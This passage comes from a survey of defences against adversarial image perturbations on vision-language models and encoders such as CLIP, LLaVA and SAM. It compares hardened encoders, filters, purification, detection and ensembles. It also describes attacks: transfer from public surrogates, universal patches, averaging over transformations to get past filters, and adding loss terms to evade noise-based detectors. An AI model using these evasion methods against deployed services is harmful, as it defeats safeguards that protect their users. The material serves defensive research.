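| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 |

FARE loses less clean performance than TeCoA. Training with the larger perturbation budget increases resistance to attacks but loses some clean accuracy. The training takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally.

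Some losses are much larger than the average. With FARE trained at 4/255, accuracy on a set of satellite images fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. LLaVA's score on a standard test of telling whether an object is in a picture also fell, from 84.5 to 76.3.

Hardening stopped ordinary transfer attacks almost completely. Schlarmann and colleagues perturbed images at 4/255 to fool OpenFlamingo, another multimodal model with a CLIP encoder, and gave them to LLaVA. LLaVA's caption score was 25.5 with the original CLIP and 115.9 with FARE trained at 2/255. But the surrogate in this test used the original CLIP, and an attacker could use FARE instead because its weights are also public. Mei and colleagues found that perturbations made with FARE transferred better to several other models than those made with CLIP. Scores from attacks with full access to the model are therefore a safer guide.

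### Adversarial training from the start

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning on ImageNet is too short and narrow. They trained a CLIP model, ΔCLIP, from scratch on perturbed web images. At each step, they perturb the images to make the model match them with the wrong captions, then train it to match them with the correct ones.

ΔCLIP correctly classified 74.8% of clean ImageNet photographs and 60.0% of those perturbed at 4/255. The figures were 70.8% and 35.4% for FARE, and 76.6% and zero for one of OpenAI's original encoders. A version of LLaVA trained with ΔCLIP scored 120.1 for captions on clean images and 100.1 on images perturbed at 4/255. ΔCLIP still had weaknesses, such as on satellite images, where its accuracy was only 37.8% without an attack and 5.0% with one.

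Training ΔCLIP took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips and used nearly 6 billion image samples, counting repeats. Wang and colleagues note that adversarial training often takes five to ten times as much computation as ordinary training. ΔCLIP is also a larger encoder than the FARE model, which may explain part of its advantage.

Training LLaVA itself on perturbed images added a second layer of protection. The most heavily trained version raised accuracy on questions at a perturbation budget of 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 74.8% to 69.5%. In a test on 60 images, attackers with full access to the model and a budget of 16/255 made this version write a chosen sentence in 3.3% of cases, compared with 65% for LLaVA with FARE and 100% with the original CLIP. This is the closest available evidence for the budgets used against commercial models,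 but the test was small, and making a model write an exact sentence is a different goal from making it describe a target image.

The highest caption scores under attack come from *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026), which trained LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP, a family of encoders that had also learned from perturbed web images and captions. The table shows caption scores under attacks with full access. The last column uses a stronger procedure, which tries several correct captions in turn and attacks the most resistant images again.

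| Encoder | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 102.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.7 | 109.7 | 87.8 | 57.2 |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the FARE encoder, so size doesn't explain its lead over FARE. Both AdvXLCLIP models lost little captioning performance on clean images, but the stronger attack still cut their caption scores by more than half. Reading text in images remained harder to protect. AdvXLCLIP-H correctly answered 42.3% of questions about such text on clean images and 17.8% under the stronger attack.

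Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's limits to the requirement that its embeddings stay close to the original CLIP's. Their comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because AdvXLCLIP was also trained on far more varied data. A smaller encoder hardened only on ImageNet labels, with no such requirement, scored 11.3 under the stronger attack, worse than FARE. The training data therefore probably matters at least as much as the embedding requirement.

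Both teams also tried adversarial training on a LLaVA model with the ordinary CLIP encoder, without success. In Malik and colleagues' test, average caption scores fell from 100.3 to 54.8 on clean images and were zero under the stronger attack. When they started with AdvXLCLIP-L instead, the same training raised average caption scores under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and accuracy on questions from 25.9% to 30.2%. The language model apparently can't learn to correct features that a small perturbation has already destroyed.

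Other researchers are still trying to improve short fine-tuning, which far more developers can afford. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) adds captions to the training signal and reports average accuracy under attack about 12% higher than label-based methods at 2/255, and 6.5% higher at 4/255. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses web images and CLIP's own training loss, with a penalty for moving the embeddings too far. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) compares models trained at several perturbation budgets but attacks each at the budget used in its training, although a real attacker can choose a larger one.

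### X-Transfer against hardened encoders

X-Transfer's universal patterns removed up to three quarters of ordinary CLIP encoders' accuracy but had little effect on hardened FARE and TeCoA encoders trained at 2/255. Huang and colleagues also tested two other kinds of universal perturbation. One has a penalty on its overall length instead of a limit on the change to each colour value, and the other is a patch that covers part of the image. The table shows the share of clean accuracy that each removed, averaged over eight datasets.

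| Perturbation | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|
| Small change to every pixel | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| Penalty on overall length | 58.3% | 27.0% |
| Patch | 96.2% | 95.8% |

Huang and colleagues think the hardened encoders failed because their training included only perturbations with a limit on each colour value. The other kinds can concentrate their changes in a few values. In an image 224 pixels square, changing every colour value by 12/255 gives a perturbation with the same overall length (L2 norm) as changing about 333 values by the full range, from 0 to 255, and leaving the rest alone. Neither encoder was trained on changes that large to individual values.

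However, the attacks were not equally strong. The patches and length-penalised patterns had no fixed size limit, only a penalty for size in the loss, so the perturbation could keep growing as long as the extra damage outweighed the penalty. Some of the difference between the rows may therefore come from larger perturbations. People can see a patch more easily than a faint pattern, but this does not protect a service that processes images automatically.

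### Robust SAM

Long and colleagues harden SAM by changing only 512 of its roughly 94 million parameters. Their defence, Robust SAM, adjusts the convolutional layers at the end of the image encoder. It factors each layer's weight matrix $W$ into three parts:

$$W = U P V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ and $U$ describe patterns in the layer's input and output, respectively. $P$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries, the singular values, set how strongly the layer passes on each pattern. Training changes only these entries. For example, if a perturbation mainly activates one pattern, lowering that pattern's singular value from 2 to 0.5 reduces the perturbation's effect on the layer's output to about a quarter.

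The training images are perturbed photographs from the VOC dataset. For each image, the loss compares SAM's output with a target that has positive scores inside the correct mask. Long and colleagues tested the defence against an attack designed for clicks, one designed for boxes, and their own cross-prompt attack, all at 16/255. The table gives the mIoU with the correct masks on COCO and on SA-1B, SAM's training dataset.

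| Images | COCO: SAM | COCO: Robust SAM | SA-1B: SAM | SA-1B: Robust SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, box prompts | 78.8 | 64.2 | 94.0 | 74.0 |
| Clean, clicks | 38.1 | 54.8 | 32.0 | 28.7 |
| Attack on clicks | 26.9 | 47.1 | 23.7 | 52.2 |
| Attack on boxes | 11.7 | 37.2 | 17.2 | 41.5 |
| Cross-prompt attack | 5.9 | 29.6 | 8.1 | 36.0 |

Long and colleagues report that their defence raises mIoU under attack by at least 15%. The smallest gain in their detailed results for four collections is about 20 points. However, results with box prompts fall by 15 to 20 points on clean images from two of these collections. Results with click prompts improved on COCO, probably because the training masks taught SAM to select a whole object when a click is ambiguous.

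Changing more parameters did not help overall. A version with LoRA resisted the click and box attacks slightly better on SA-1B, but its score on clean images with box prompts fell to 58.0. Fine-tuning nearly the whole model reduced that score to 8.6, apparently because the model overfitted to the perturbed training images.

Long and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to the defence. They trained Robust SAM on a fixed set of perturbed images, whereas the training method of Mądry and colleagues computes new perturbations as the weights change. Long and colleagues also report no attack recomputed on the finished model, so their results apply to an attacker who uses public SAM as the surrogate and doesn't know about the defence. An attacker who does know has a good starting point, because all but 512 of Robust SAM's parameters are public.

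### Compression, filters and purification

Filtering the input takes less work because it needs no change to the model. JPEG compression rounds off fine detail, which may contain much of the perturbation, and added noise partly overwrites the perturbation, as *I2V-DETACH* (2026) explains. Diffusion purification adds noise to the image, then uses an image-generating model to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation.

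Jia and colleagues found that JPEG compression lowered the attacks' success rates on commercial models by only a few points. They also tested five other defences, including two learned methods and median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Against these five, IAU-FOA still succeeded about 66% of the time on average, roughly 19 points less than without a defence. M-Attack-V2's success rate averaged 42.8% across all six defences, a drop of 21 points.

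One of the filters shows why large perturbations survive simple processing. It rounds each colour value to the nearest of 16 levels, which are 17 units apart on the 0 to 255 scale. An attack at 16/255 might raise a value from 120 to 136. The filter changes the clean value to 119 and leaves the perturbed one at 136, so the difference grows from 16 to 17.

*DP^2-VL* (2026) tested diffusion purification and JPEG compression on perturbations that people add to private photographs to stop models from learning who is in them. Purification weakened the perturbations more than JPEG did, but it may also have distorted details that identify people. It might therefore remove information that a service needs to read small print or recognise faces.

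There is less evidence on resizing. It may have helped protect MiniGPT-4 from X-Transfer, but it is less likely to stop M-Attack, which uses random crops that make the perturbation work at more than one scale.

### Attackers who know about the defence

None of these filters is secret, so an attacker can include them in the search. If $t$ is a random transformation, such as compression at an unknown quality or resizing by an unknown amount, and $L$ is the loss that the attacker wants to raise, the attack solves:

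$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[L\left(f(t(x+\delta))\right)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model under attack or, in a transfer attack, the surrogate. Averaging over many transformations favours perturbations that remain effective under all of them.

JPEG compression and similar steps involve rounding. A tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An ordinary attack then fails because it has no direction to follow, even if many perturbations would fool the model. This is called gradient masking, and it can make a weak defence look strong. The usual remedy is to run the real defence on the image but replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

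*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) describes a test for purifiers that addresses both problems. For each image, the test scores a defence on the most damaging of several attacks, including perturbations designed to survive random compression, resizing, noise and blur. It then attacks through the defence, checks whether tripling the number of steps does more damage, and tries several perturbation budgets. If accuracy rises with a larger budget, the attack must be faulty, because the larger budget permits every perturbation the smaller one does.

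Malik and colleagues' work on random noise shows why these checks matter. Adding noise to each image before passing it to an ordinary LLaVA model raised scores under attack from near zero to about the level of hardened models, with little loss on clean images. The defence still worked when the attacker averaged over many noisy versions, as in the formula above. Noise raised the similarity between the features of perturbed and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71, so it seems to push the features back towards their normal values. But the protection did not hold against an attacker with full access who fully adapted the attack to the defence. Noise may still help against transfer attacks, where the attacker knows less.

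Instructions to the language model are an even weaker defence. Malik and colleagues warned LLaVA in the prompt that the image might contain a perturbation, but this helped only slightly when LLaVA used the ordinary CLIP encoder. Asking commercial models to reason for longer has not reliably helped.

### Detection

A service could instead try to recognise perturbed images and reject them. Malik and colleagues found that, in an ordinary CLIP encoder, adding noise moved the features of perturbed images much further than those of clean ones. A detector could therefore compare an image's features before and after adding noise, though they did not test one. An attacker who expected this check could add a loss term that keeps the features stable under noise.

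Monitoring for suspicious queries does little to stop transfer attacks, which may need only one query. Detectors that inspect each image can also raise many false alarms when few images are perturbed. Suppose 100 of every million uploaded images are perturbed, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of clean images. It would flag 95 perturbed images and about 10,000 clean ones. Rejecting every flagged image would inconvenience many ordinary users, and checking them by hand would take a lot of work.

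### Private and varied encoders

A company can prevent white-box attacks by training its own encoder and keeping the weights secret. With full access, a perturbation budget of 2/255 was enough to reduce the original CLIP's accuracy to zero, while O-Attack needed 16/255 to fool commercial models about 80% of the time. Without the weights, attackers therefore have to make larger changes, which people or detectors are more likely to notice.

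Using an encoder that is new to the attacker does not stop transfer, because it can still share weaknesses with public encoders. X-Transfer's patterns worked on nine CLIP encoders outside its pools, some of which had different developers, designs and training data.

Using several different encoders should help more, if an attack has to fool all of them. Suppose an attack fools one encoder 80% of the time and another 40% of the time. If the service picks one of the two at random for each image, the attack succeeds 60% of the time on average. If the service runs both and rejects any image on which they disagree, the attack succeeds at most 40% of the time. Running both roughly doubles the computation needed to encode images, and the service will also reject some clean ones. Fu and colleagues found that plain attacks transfer poorly between CLIP models, which favours this approach, but attacks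 on large ensembles are designed to find perturbations that work on many encoders at once.

The tests on commercial models can't show which of these defences works best in practice, because the researchers had no access to the models' encoders or to any filters the services apply to images. When a newer model resists an attack better, as the GPT-5.6 models did in Jia and colleagues' tests, the cause could be a hardened encoder, a change in how the service prepares images, or an encoder that is less similar to the surrogates.
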